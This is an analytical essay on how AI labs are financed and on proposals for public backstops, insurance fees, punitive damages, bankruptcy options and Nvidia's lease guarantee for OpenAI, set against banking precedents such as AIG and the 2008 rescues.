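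A developer would still want to understate its own risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees. Most of the experts would therefore have to be independent. Trout also recommends that the fee depend on how much computing power the developer uses. Trout criticises the government's old fees for nuclear cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. A fee based on computing power would have the same fault unless it also fell when a developer improved its safeguards.

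The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many supporters. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, but if one developer gave the whole $4 million, it would add nothing. This gives developers a reason to support research that helps all of them, but also to disguise one contribution as several, which the government would have to police.

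*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes the broader objection that such schemes may encourage the risks they insure if the state pays for the harm while the companies keep the profits. Trout's answer depends on setting the fee correctly, since an underpriced fee would be a subsidy. Acharya and colleagues similarly expected political pressure to push down the price of central bank support.

### Damages for near misses

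Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would rely on the courts. If a lab's AI did limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages, an extra payment beyond compensation, to reflect that risk. Suppose an accident did $10 million of damage, but the same conduct had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, so in this simplified case the lab would pay $110 million in total.

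Weil's proposal deals with moral hazard by charging the lab for a risk it has already taken, while it still has money to pay. After a real catastrophe, it might have none. No insurer or official has to estimate the risk beforehand.

Trout's paper on the government as insurer objects that courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might be unconstitutional. Some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first. Juries would also have to guess at very small probabilities, so a lab might gain more from spending on lawyers than on safeguards. These objections seem strongest for new kinds of failure. After a well-understood near miss, a court would know more about what had gone wrong than an insurer could have known in advance.

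Weil's proposal could also make insurance harder to buy. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, report that other scholars want to limit or ban punitive damages so that insurers can predict their losses. Higher damages would make a lab's mistakes more expensive but would not create a fund for the victims of a later catastrophe.

### Compensating victims or keeping the firm alive

An insurer of last resort and a lender of last resort deal with different losses. If a lab runs short of cash because its investors lose confidence, a lender might save it, but liability insurance pays nothing because the lab has injured nobody. If the lab has caused enormous harm, a loan only replaces its debt to victims with a debt to the lender, without reducing what it owes.

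Suppose a lab owes its victims $8 billion and has assets worth $3 billion. Under the plan to make the rest of the industry pay a bankrupt lab's remaining debts, the victims would receive the lab's $3 billion and another $5 billion from its rivals, and the owners would lose the company. If a lender instead advanced the missing $5 billion, the victims would also be paid in full, but the lab would have no assets left, so the lender could recover its money only from the lab's future profits. The lender would then have a reason to keep the lab running.

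Ordinary liability insurance is less harsh on the owners. If the lab had a policy for the full $8 billion, the insurer would pay and the owners would keep the company and its $3 billion. The premium and the inspections therefore matter a great deal. An insurer can set its terms before the accident, whereas a lender of last resort often has to decide within days whether a firm is sound.

Claims for harm usually take longer to resolve. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. A fund could start paying victims while a court decided what to do with the lab. That would remove one argument for rescuing the lab, though officials might still fear that its failure would hurt its lenders and customers.

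## The debate over a federal backstop for OpenAI

Trout's plan would charge AI developers for public insurance against the worst harm they might do. The November 2025 debate was mostly about another kind of support, a government guarantee for the loans that pay for AI chips and data centres. It began with a brief remark by OpenAI's finance chief, and within days people were using "backstop", "bailout", "subsidy" and "insurance" almost interchangeably.

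### Friar's remark

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance chips. *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, transcribes the exchange. Friar said government could supply "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". A backstop is a promise to pay or lend if a borrower cannot meet its obligations. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." But she said that nothing was in the works.

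Friar said she wanted a guarantee because it would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that a company can borrow. A hypothetical example shows both effects. A lab buys chips for 100 with a one-year loan. The lab has a one-in-ten chance of failing, in which case the chips resell for 40. Lenders want to earn 4 per cent on average and, without a guarantee, will lend no more than 70.

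| | No guarantee | Free government guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan | 70 | 90 |
| Owners' money | 30 | 10 |
| Interest rate | 9.2% | 4% |
| Interest if the lab survives | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Government's expected loss | 0 | 5.4 |

With a guarantee, the lab borrows more, pays less interest and risks a third as much of its owners' money. The guarantee moves the expected loss to the government without making the chips a safer investment. A government fee that covered this loss would cancel the lab's saving. A guarantee can save money overall only if the government judges the risk better than private lenders do, or can bear it more cheaply.

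### Two days of clarifications

Within hours, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that American strength in technology needs industrial capacity, which companies and government have to build together.

The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. His reason, quoted in ITPro's *'Governments should not pick winners or losers'*, was that the United States has at least five major frontier model companies and "If one fails, others will take its place". He also doubted that anyone had asked for a bailout, according to CNBC's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025). On 7 November unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according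 to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post on 6 November that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI should fail if it could not fix its own mistakes. *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (Bajwa, 2025) quotes him as saying that "The ecosystem and economy would be fine" in that case. However, Altman said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. The interviewer's phrase "chip investment" could mean factories or purchases of chips, so the transcript doesn't settle which Friar had in mind.

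Altman also had to explain an earlier remark. On 17 October the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him whether the government would end up insuring AI companies, as it does nuclear plants. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman answered that when something gets big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort", as in past financial crises. He expected this to happen with AI because of its economic importance, but did not want the government to write OpenAI's insurance policies.

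In the November post he limited the idea to catastrophes only a government could deal with, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country, according to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025). This was narrower than his October statement, which used financial examples. Both statements can be sincere, since a chief executive may predict a rescue without wanting one. Lenders who believe the prediction will charge less for risk, whatever the company wants.

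### Four kinds of support

The people arguing about Friar's remark had at least four different policies in mind.

| Support | What the government provides | When it pays | Example from the debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay the lenders | If the borrower defaults | Friar's backstop for chips |
| Subsidy | A grant or tax credit | At once, even if the company does well | A tax credit for data centres |
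| Emergency loan | Cash that the company must repay | When private lenders refuse | Lending under Section 13(3) |
| Catastrophe insurance | Compensation for people harmed | After a disaster | Altman's "insurer of last resort" in November |

Tax credits and guarantees affect risk-taking differently. A 35 per cent tax credit on $10 billion of equipment costs the government $3.5 billion whether or not the investment succeeds. It encourages companies to build more, but they still lose the rest of their money if nobody wants what they have built. A guarantee costs the government nothing at first and the most when the investment does worst. Officials could refuse to make an emergency loan, but they have to honour a guarantee.

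These distinctions help in assessing a charge of hypocrisy against Altman. Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, pointed to a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House on 27 October. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025), OpenAI asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, and for tax credits for AI servers and data centres. Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but left room for a good deal of other public money. Read literally, the letter does not contradict him, because the guarantees were meant for manufacturers and the data centres would get only a tax credit. But in March OpenAI had also asked for loans for companies "building AI infrastructure", which is closer to what he disowned.

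### Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, raised the difference between these statements in a letter to Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on 18 November. She asked whether officials had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company. She also suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have no choice but to rescue it.

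Warren's evidence was that OpenAI had complicated deals with suppliers and lost more than three dollars for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025. That doesn't establish a motive. Altman said OpenAI was spending so early because having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious danger than having too much. But the motive matters less than Warren implies in her letter, because a company that has become entangled by accident is just as hard to let fail.

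The White House did not answer, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. On 28 January 2026, Warren (2026) wrote to Altman, noting that he had turned down guarantees for OpenAI but not for the whole industry, and that OpenAI would benefit greatly from an industry-wide scheme. She asked how far guarantees would reduce the company's debt payments and whether it would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She requested answers by 13 February.

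### A 5 per cent public stake

By July 2026 OpenAI had its own proposal for sharing the gains and was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way for the public to benefit from AI. Young (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks to hand Trump's White House a $43bn stake* that the stake was worth $43 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $860 billion.

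A stake of this size gives the government little financial reason to rescue the company. If $50 billion of public money preserved shares worth $200 billion, a government with 5 per cent of them would keep shares worth $10 billion, and the other owners would keep the remaining $190 billion.

The political reasons are probably stronger. Officials who had accepted the shares would have to explain why the shares had become worthless, and lenders might take the stake as a sign that the government would not let the company fail. Local governments in Germany owned the savings banks and guaranteed their debts, but they owned the banks outright and the guarantee was a legal one, so the case is a weak guide to a small shareholding. A stake also creates a conflict of interest, because a regulator that delayed a dangerous model could reduce the value of the government's shares.

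The government took 79.9 per cent of AIG in 2008 in exchange for a rescue, and the loss fell on owners whose company had already failed. OpenAI's owners would instead give up 5 per cent while the company was doing well, and the gift would not make a later rescue any more expensive for them. A stake would discourage risk-taking more if the law also required the existing owners to lose their shares before the company received any emergency money.

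### Would a failed lab endanger the country?

The fullest case against a rescue is *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Scherer goes through the arguments AI companies might make for a bailout in a crash and rejects them all.

One argument for a backstop is national security. Friar had called AI almost "a national strategic asset", and the journalist Shakeel Hashim said a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" if beating China is a matter of survival. Albergotti (2025) quotes Hashim in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* as the main objection to his view. One precedent is Lockheed, which the government rescued in 1971 because it was the country's largest defence contractor.

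Scherer answers that chatbots and AI agents make too many errors for military use, and that the Pentagon's research agency could pay directly for anything valuable. His point about errors relies partly on tests from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved too much since then for it to be enough on its own. A better answer is that security depends on keeping the models, staff and computers at work, which does not require saving the shareholders. When General Motors and Chrysler failed in 2009, the government lent them money to keep operating while they restructured their debts in bankruptcy, and both emerged within weeks. A similar loan could keep a lab running and stop a foreign buyer from acquiring its models. It might be expensive, since the two carmakers received about $80 billion in all.

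Another argument concerns growth. Within weeks of ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half the growth in national output and that a reversal "would risk recession". Scherer cites later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to output in 2025. Imports may explain part of the difference. If a company spends $10 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so national output does not rise.

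The argument about growth is more persuasive when it concerns share prices. About 60 per cent of Americans own shares, and in March 2026 the American stock market was worth more than twice the country's annual output, so a crash would make many households cut their spending. But paying one lab's debts would not restore prices that investors no longer believed in. Aid to households would support their spending more directly. The labs themselves also employ few people. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees, while General Motors had 242,000 in 2008, although the labs' spending supports many jobs at builders and suppliers.

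The strongest argument for a backstop is contagion, the spread of losses from one firm to others. AI companies have borrowed from private credit funds with close ties to banks, so a failed lab could hurt lenders that have nothing to do with AI. Scherer accepts that this could happen, but he would let the lab fail and protect the financial system instead. He favours stronger balance sheets for large financial firms and "speed bankruptcy", in which a failed firm's creditors immediately become its owners.

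The plan's weakness is that much of it does not exist yet. Scherer thinks politicians have weakened the 2010 reforms, so officials in a crash might not have the safe alternative he describes. He also plays down past contagion, writing that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank posed no real danger to other banks, though he says elsewhere that it set off the run on First Republic. He would reply that few other banks had so many uninsured deposits, which is a fair reason to think the danger was small but does not show there was none.

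### Letting a lab go bankrupt

Sacks's point about the other four labs is the simplest argument against a rescue. Albergotti adds that a technology company is mostly a group of talented people, and that its failure usefully frees them to work elsewhere. In 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, almost all of its employees said they would leave for Microsoft. The argument is strong if one lab fails because it was badly run, but much weaker if all of them fail together because investors lose faith in AI, which is when the government would be under the most pressure to step in. Even when rivals take over a failed lab's customers, they don't have to take on its debts.

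Replacing failed companies can harm competition even when it succeeds. Scherer expects the largest cloud companies to buy smaller ones in a crash and ask regulators to overlook that harm, which he regards as a hidden bailout. US Steel obtained similar leniency in 1907.

Scherer's strongest argument is that technology companies are not banks. A bank can't spend months in bankruptcy because its customers need their deposits to pay bills, but most other companies can. Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while a court holds off its creditors, so a sound lab that is short of cash does not need a lender of last resort. The best reply is that pausing old debts brings in no new money. A lab that spends more than it earns would still have to find a lender during the bankruptcy, and its researchers could leave at any time.

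Rescues also reward bad bets, and Scherer thinks these bets would soon need rescuing again. AI chips last less than ten years, whereas railway tracks and fibre-optic cables last for decades. He would therefore judge a company's solvency by what its assets would sell for today. This test is generally too strict because it relies on panic prices, but it is close to right for ageing chips, since their price would keep falling after the panic ended.

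Scherer would refuse help even if a war or some other outside shock caused the crash, whereas Cordella and Levy Yeyati's model supports rescues limited to such shocks. Scherer expects companies that were already fragile to blame the shock, and he cites the airlines that the government helped after the attacks of September 2001. Nearly all the large ones later went bankrupt or sold themselves to a rival. This suggests that it is hard to separate bad luck from weakness at the time, though it doesn't show that it is always impossible.

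### Is a promise never to rescue believable?

On 29 October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies. Casar's *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (2026) rejects emergency loans under Section 13(3), capital injections, debt guarantees and use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a pool of money that the Treasury controls. Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy. Executives who had taken excessive risks or broken the law would return their gains and anything bought with those gains, including yachts and survival bunkers. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists the support the sponsors want for everyone else, such as public jobs, unemployment insurance and housing assistance.

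The resolution would not change any law even if the House passed it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress five days later, and Waters is in line to lead the House Financial Services Committee, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the resolution in January. Manríquez (2026), in *'Let Them Fail'*, points out that officials could use Section 13(3) and the Exchange Stabilization Fund without a new vote in Congress. A binding ban would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. It might win some Republican support, since Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urges the party to adopt the same position.

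The wording also leaves a loophole. The resolution is aimed at rescues of insolvent AI companies, but a lab in trouble would claim that it was solvent and only short of cash, and officials who wanted to help could agree.

Sacks's promise is even weaker, because he made it in a post on his personal account and based it on the argument that other labs would replace one that failed. That argument does not apply to a crash that hits all the labs. His later warning about a recession gave lenders reason to think the government might intervene. The government already supports the industry in smaller ways. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* mentions a $1 billion federal loan to restart a Three Mile Island reactor that will power Microsoft's data centres.

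Officials will keep a promise not to rescue a company only if *L* < *C* + *P*, where *L* is the damage they believe a rescue would prevent, *C* is the rescue's cost, and *P* is the political penalty for breaking their word. If *L* is 100 and *C* is 40, they will break the promise unless *P* is above 60. A resolution or a public pledge raises *P*. Preparing for an orderly bankruptcy lowers *L*, and if *L* fell to 50, any *P* above 10 would be enough for them to keep the promise.

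The events of 2008 suggest that *P* alone is not reliable. Anger over the Bear Stearns rescue did not stop officials from lending to AIG after they saw the damage from Lehman's failure. Pledges not to rescue AI labs are therefore most believable when a single lab fails and has healthy rivals and few large lenders, and least believable in an industry-wide crash. A tested plan for keeping a bankrupt lab's services running would help more than stronger language from Congress.

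### What bond prices could show

Investors who expect a rescue should accept less interest on a risky company's debt. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. They need about 5 percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If they think the government would repay them in six defaults out of ten, they need only about 2. An unexplained gap of 3 points would be good evidence that they expect help.

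Measuring such a gap for OpenAI would be difficult. Nobody knows its true chance of default, and Warren notes that it has comparatively little debt of its own because its partners have borrowed to build for it. Studying those partners' bonds is more promising. An event study like O'Hara and Shaw's could cover the two days in November 2025 when Friar raised the idea of a guarantee and Sacks and Altman rejected it. If investors took her seriously, the extra interest on the partners' bonds should have fallen after her remark and risen again after the denials, relative to that on the bonds of similar companies outside AI.

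Warren's letters and the preamble to the resolution discuss the industry's debts at length, but they contain no measurement of this kind. Casar has said that the industry's billionaires "expect taxpayers to bail them out". He may be right, but lenders would also lend heavily to AI companies if they simply believed that the companies would succeed.

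## Chipmakers' guarantees for AI labs' commitments

While politicians argued over a public backstop for AI, chipmakers began to provide private ones. *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (Hoffman, July 2026) reported that Nvidia would back OpenAI's lease at the largest data centre ever built with $250 billion. The title refers to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that OpenAI will install there. OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, which agencies give to companies they think unlikely to default. Its landlord, the Japanese group SoftBank, did not want to rely on OpenAI alone for the rent, so Nvidia in effect co-signed the lease.

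The guarantee Nvidia signed on 17 August has a much lower cap of $105 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of company filings, *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers leases for OpenAI's first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. The $250 billion figure may have included later stages of the project.

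### Who pays if OpenAI can't

The arrangement in Ohio works roughly like this.

1. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, builds the campus and leases it to OpenAI. Developers generally borrow against such leases, so their lenders care about who will pay the rent.
2. Nvidia promises to pay after "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events", meaning that the tenant has gone bust or has missed payments and not made them good.
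3. The promise takes effect as each lease begins, so Nvidia is not liable for buildings that nobody has finished.
4. OpenAI fills the buildings with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia earns its profit on the sale.
5. The cap on the guarantee declines over 20 years.

If the cap fell evenly and OpenAI failed after five years, Nvidia could owe up to about $79 billion. The landlord and its lenders would bear any loss beyond the cap. A new tenant would reduce the bill, but one would be hard to find if OpenAI had failed because demand for computing had collapsed. SB Energy states that it has so far made no agreement with any government body on funding the power plants that the campus needs.

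By 25 October Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees, but its maximum liability had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion. The OpenAI guarantee still accounted for $105 billion of that, so the guarantees for other partners had grown from $3.5 billion to $13 billion. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The OpenAI guarantee binds the company whoever runs it, and coverage of Nvidia's results the following week still put it at $105 billion.

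Nvidia supports data centres in other ways. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a count by the news site The Information that totals $164.5 billion when it includes other commitments, such as promises to buy computing capacity. Through its investments, Nvidia also owns part of SB Energy, the landlord in Ohio, and OpenAI, the tenant there.

Broadcom, a supplier to Anthropic, gave it similar backing a few weeks before Nvidia's deal, according to Hoffman. Broadcom's guarantees for other companies totaled $29 billion in its accounts nearest to 30 June, but that figure doesn't show how much supports Anthropic.

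### How a lab pays its bills

A frontier lab spends money long before it knows what a model will earn. Customers cover part of the cost, and investors cover much of the rest by buying shares. Many of those investors are also suppliers. Amazon and Alphabet, for example, own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, while Nvidia and Microsoft have agreed to invest in it.

Labs can also borrow against their chips. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan arranged in June 2025 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and rent it to other companies until they have their money back. McNulty doubts they would want to, because about 9 per cent of data-centre GPUs fail each year, or nearly 50 a day in a cluster this size, and the engineers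 who know how to keep it running might leave if the lenders took over.

These sources of money would dry up in different ways.

| Source | What happens if confidence goes | Closest equivalent at a bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | Investors refuse to buy new ones but can't return the old ones | Owners' capital |
| Long-term loans | Lenders wait for repayment unless the lab breaks the terms | Long-term bonds |
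| Credit lines and short-term debt | Lenders may refuse to lend more or to renew | Continental Illinois's short-term borrowing |
| Data-centre leases | The rent stays due, and the landlord can act if the lab misses it | Rent on branches |
| Computing contracts | The supplier can cut off service if the lab doesn't pay | No close equivalent |
| Customers' payments | Customers switch to another lab | Fees and interest from borrowers |

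### Could a lab suffer a run?

Unlike Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, most of a lab's backers can't withdraw their money on demand. If investors lose faith in a lab, it keeps the cash they have already given it.

How long that cash lasts depends on the lab's bills. A hypothetical lab with $30 billion in the bank, $3 billion a month from customers and $5 billion a month in costs could go 15 months without new money. If new leases raised its monthly costs to $6 billion, the cash would last 10 months. If worried customers also left and its monthly income fell to $2 billion, the cash would last seven and a half months. The lab could still shut down abruptly, because a supplier it hadn't paid could cut off its computers and stop it from serving its remaining customers.

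Fear can be self-fulfilling here too. Say a lab needs $30 billion to finish a model and asks ten investors for $3 billion each. If all ten agree, each gets back $4 billion. If several refuse, the lab can't finish the model, and anyone who has paid loses most of their money. An investor who expects the others to refuse should therefore refuse as well, even though all ten would profit if they all agreed. The depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model face much the same problem.

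The lab's problem is easier to solve, though, because the lab can offer each investor a contract that takes effect only if the other nine sign too, so nobody risks being the only one to pay. A bank can't make such a deal with thousands of depositors during a panic. Nervous investors also don't have to hurry, since those who refuse first don't take cash away from those who wait. A lab is therefore more likely to see investors slowly withhold new money than to face a run. It would be more like a bank if it relied on debt it had to renew every few weeks.

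The companies around the labs look more vulnerable. In one week of October 2026, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power, fell by 15 to 20 per cent, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15 per cent. Higher borrowing costs take cash out of a company when it refinances old debt, while a falling share price does not. Interest on $10 billion of debt is $1.5 billion a year at 15 per cent, compared with $800 million at 8 per cent.

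Investors can also withdraw some of the money that finances data centres. Private credit funds lend to companies outside the banking system, and nervous investors have been asking these funds for their money back, according to David Dayen of *The American Prospect*. The Federal Reserve found that net outflows had continued at business development companies, funds that mostly lend to smaller firms, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Such limits protect a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but can also frighten investors in other funds.

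### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 was the first to include a section on borrowing for data centres. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the main figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

| What the Federal Reserve measured | Latest figure | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt issued for advanced computing (by October 2026) | Over $680 billion | $130 billion |
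| Its share of investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies | About 31% | Under 6% |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion | |
| Seven companies' signed leases that have not started | Over $1 trillion | |
| The same companies' take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Over $2 trillion | |
| Largest US bank holding companies' exposure | Close to $1 trillion | |

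The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. A take-or-pay contract requires a company to pay for something even if the company doesn't use it. A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will be worth at least a certain amount at a later date. If a company guarantees that a building will be worth $10 billion when its lease ends, and the building then sells for $7 billion, the company pays the $3 billion difference.

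Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech on 16 November that the "potential maximum nominal value" of the leases, contracts and guarantees was above $3 trillion. The Federal Reserve warns that these figures are "not directly comparable" with debt, partly because it counts a dollar due in 20 years the same as a dollar due today. A lease that costs $5 billion a year for 20 years counts as $100 billion, but at 5 per cent interest a company would need only about $62 billion today to cover it. A company also gets the use of a building in return for its lease payments, and it may never have to pay anything on a guarantee.

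For comparison, Barr expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by midyear.

Very little of the $3 trillion backs labs or other outside companies. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' accounts and got $3.18 trillion. Leases that had not started made up $1.14 trillion, and supply contracts another $1.93 trillion. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, or about 4 per cent. Nvidia's later Ohio guarantee would raise that to $220 billion, about 7 per cent. Alphabet had guaranteed the most at mid-year, $51.4 billion. These totals count some risks twice. Meta, for instance, owes rent on a Louisiana campus and has guaranteed the value of the same buildings.

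So the $3 trillion mostly reflects the largest technology companies' own spending promises. They may well be able to afford it. 樊, citing the Federal Reserve's report, notes that strong cash flow has limited how much the large cloud companies need to borrow, at least until this year. But developers and suppliers borrow on the strength of those promises, so if a company tried to back out, its trouble would spread to those borrowers.

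### How a lab's failure would spread

A failed lab would stop paying its landlords and cloud suppliers. If a large company had guaranteed the rent, its shareholders would take the loss. Without a guarantee, the loss would fall on whoever had financed the buildings. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of that debt, and banks lend to many of those funds.

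The banks' figure of nearly $1 trillion measures their exposure rather than what they would lose. It includes exposure to electricity companies and to giants such as Microsoft, most of which could survive one lab's failure. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) describes banks in Europe as not materially exposed to a fall in AI assets, but warns that they could still suffer through their links with funds and insurers.

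The ECB is also concerned about circular financing, in which companies invest in their own customers. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into a lab and the lab spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales although nobody outside the circle has paid for anything. The lab may use the chips well, but the sale is weak evidence that the public wants more AI. When one company in the circle cuts its spending, others may find that they had fewer real customers than they thought.

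Complicated finance can also make investors fear for companies that have lost nothing. Barr said that opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Similar confusion helped to spread the runs of 1907. Secrecy could calm depositors at a clearing house's member banks because the banks backed one another, but nobody backs all the companies that finance data centres.

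Dayen traces a path from data centres to taxpayers through life insurance. Private equity firms own life insurers and use the insurers' money to buy private credit loans. Andrew Granato and Pranjal Drall found that in 2024 insurers owned by private equity put 49.5 per cent of their new investment into privately placed assets, compared with about 14 per cent at independent insurers. When a life insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders and charges the surviving insurers. In 44 states those insurers can recover the whole charge through tax credits over several years.

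This works much like the shared charge on nuclear reactors, except that taxpayers eventually refund it. The fund also collects nothing from the insurer that took the risk, because that insurer has already failed. But Granato and Drall estimate that more than 15 per cent of the private credit loans would have to default before insurers became insolvent. One lab's failure probably wouldn't cause that many defaults by itself, though a collapse in demand for data centres might.

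Share prices could spread the damage faster. Situational Awareness, an investment fund founded by a former OpenAI employee and worth $45 billion at its height, lost 67 per cent of its portfolio's value in July 2026 and sold nearly all its shares. The losses came after investors became less optimistic, even though no lab had failed.

### Is Nvidia another AIG?

Hoffman compares Nvidia with AIG because both took a risky borrower's debts and made them look safe.

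AIG ran out of cash quickly in 2008 because it had to hand over collateral as the mortgage securities it had insured lost value and its own credit rating fell, even if the borrowers had not defaulted. Nvidia would have to pay under its Ohio guarantee only if a tenant became insolvent or failed to pay rent, so damage to OpenAI's reputation alone would not trigger a payment.

Nvidia also has far more money coming in. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia kept 74.8 per cent of that quarter's revenue after the cost of making its products, or about $87 billion before other expenses. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same three months. If it kept that money instead, it could cover the Ohio guarantee in less than a year, even if the full amount came due at once.

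That calculation assumes the revenue continues. OpenAI would be most likely to fail in a slump that also hit Nvidia's other customers. Kress expects the major labs to provide only about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, but cloud companies also buy chips to serve the labs, so Nvidia's true dependence on them is greater. Nvidia's nearly $100 billion of shares in other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would lose value at the same time.

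Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers may be the larger danger. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Its forecast for the next quarter implies production costs of about $37 billion, so the commitments equal more than ten quarters of production at that rate. In a crash, Nvidia might have to pay for unwanted chips while its guarantees came due. AIG had a similar weakness, because the fall in house prices that triggered its payments also damaged its other investments.

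General Electric and General Motors, which Hoffman also mentions, are closer parallels because both had lending arms that nearly brought them down in 2008. Investors have noticed the risk this time. In July the price of insurance against default by Nvidia, Broadcom, Alphabet and several other technology companies reached a record high.

The guarantee also makes a public rescue harder to rule out. Officials might be willing to let OpenAI fail, but they would hesitate if its unpaid rent threatened Nvidia, which supplies most of its rivals. Investors who understood this might trust Nvidia's guarantees partly because they expected the government to protect Nvidia.

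### Would a supplier restrain its customer?

Nvidia has good reason to monitor OpenAI. Unlike an official who lends public money, Nvidia would pay for a default itself, and its OpenAI shares could become worthless if OpenAI failed. It probably also knows more than a bank about how many chips a lab can use.

Nvidia also profits when the lab spends more. In an invented example, Nvidia sells chips for 100 that cost 25 to make, and guarantees 100 of rent for each data centre. A second data centre doubles the lab's chance of failing, and if the lab fails, Nvidia must pay all the guaranteed rent.

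| | One data centre | Two data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit on chips | 75 | 150 |
| Guaranteed rent | 100 | 200 |
| Chance that the lab fails | 10% | 20% |
| Expected cost of the guarantee | 10 | 40 |
| Nvidia's expected gain | 65 | 110 |

A guarantor that sold no chips would want at least 30 more in fees to back the second data centre. Nvidia makes a net gain of 45 without charging any fee, and would refuse only if the expansion pushed the chance of failure above 42.5 per cent. A chipmaker can therefore watch its customer closely, judge the risk correctly, and still encourage spending that an ordinary lender would stop.

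Chipmakers may also be too optimistic about their products. GPU designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a customer has pledged as collateral for a loan, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors seem to value the chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia does. Nvidia may know more than they do, but a seller has an obvious incentive to believe its goods will keep their value.

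The landlord's lenders have less reason to monitor OpenAI because Nvidia has guaranteed the rent. Insured depositors in Kansas and Nebraska likewise largely stopped monitoring their banks' condition. It is too early to tell whether the guarantee has made OpenAI less careful, since much of the campus is not yet built.

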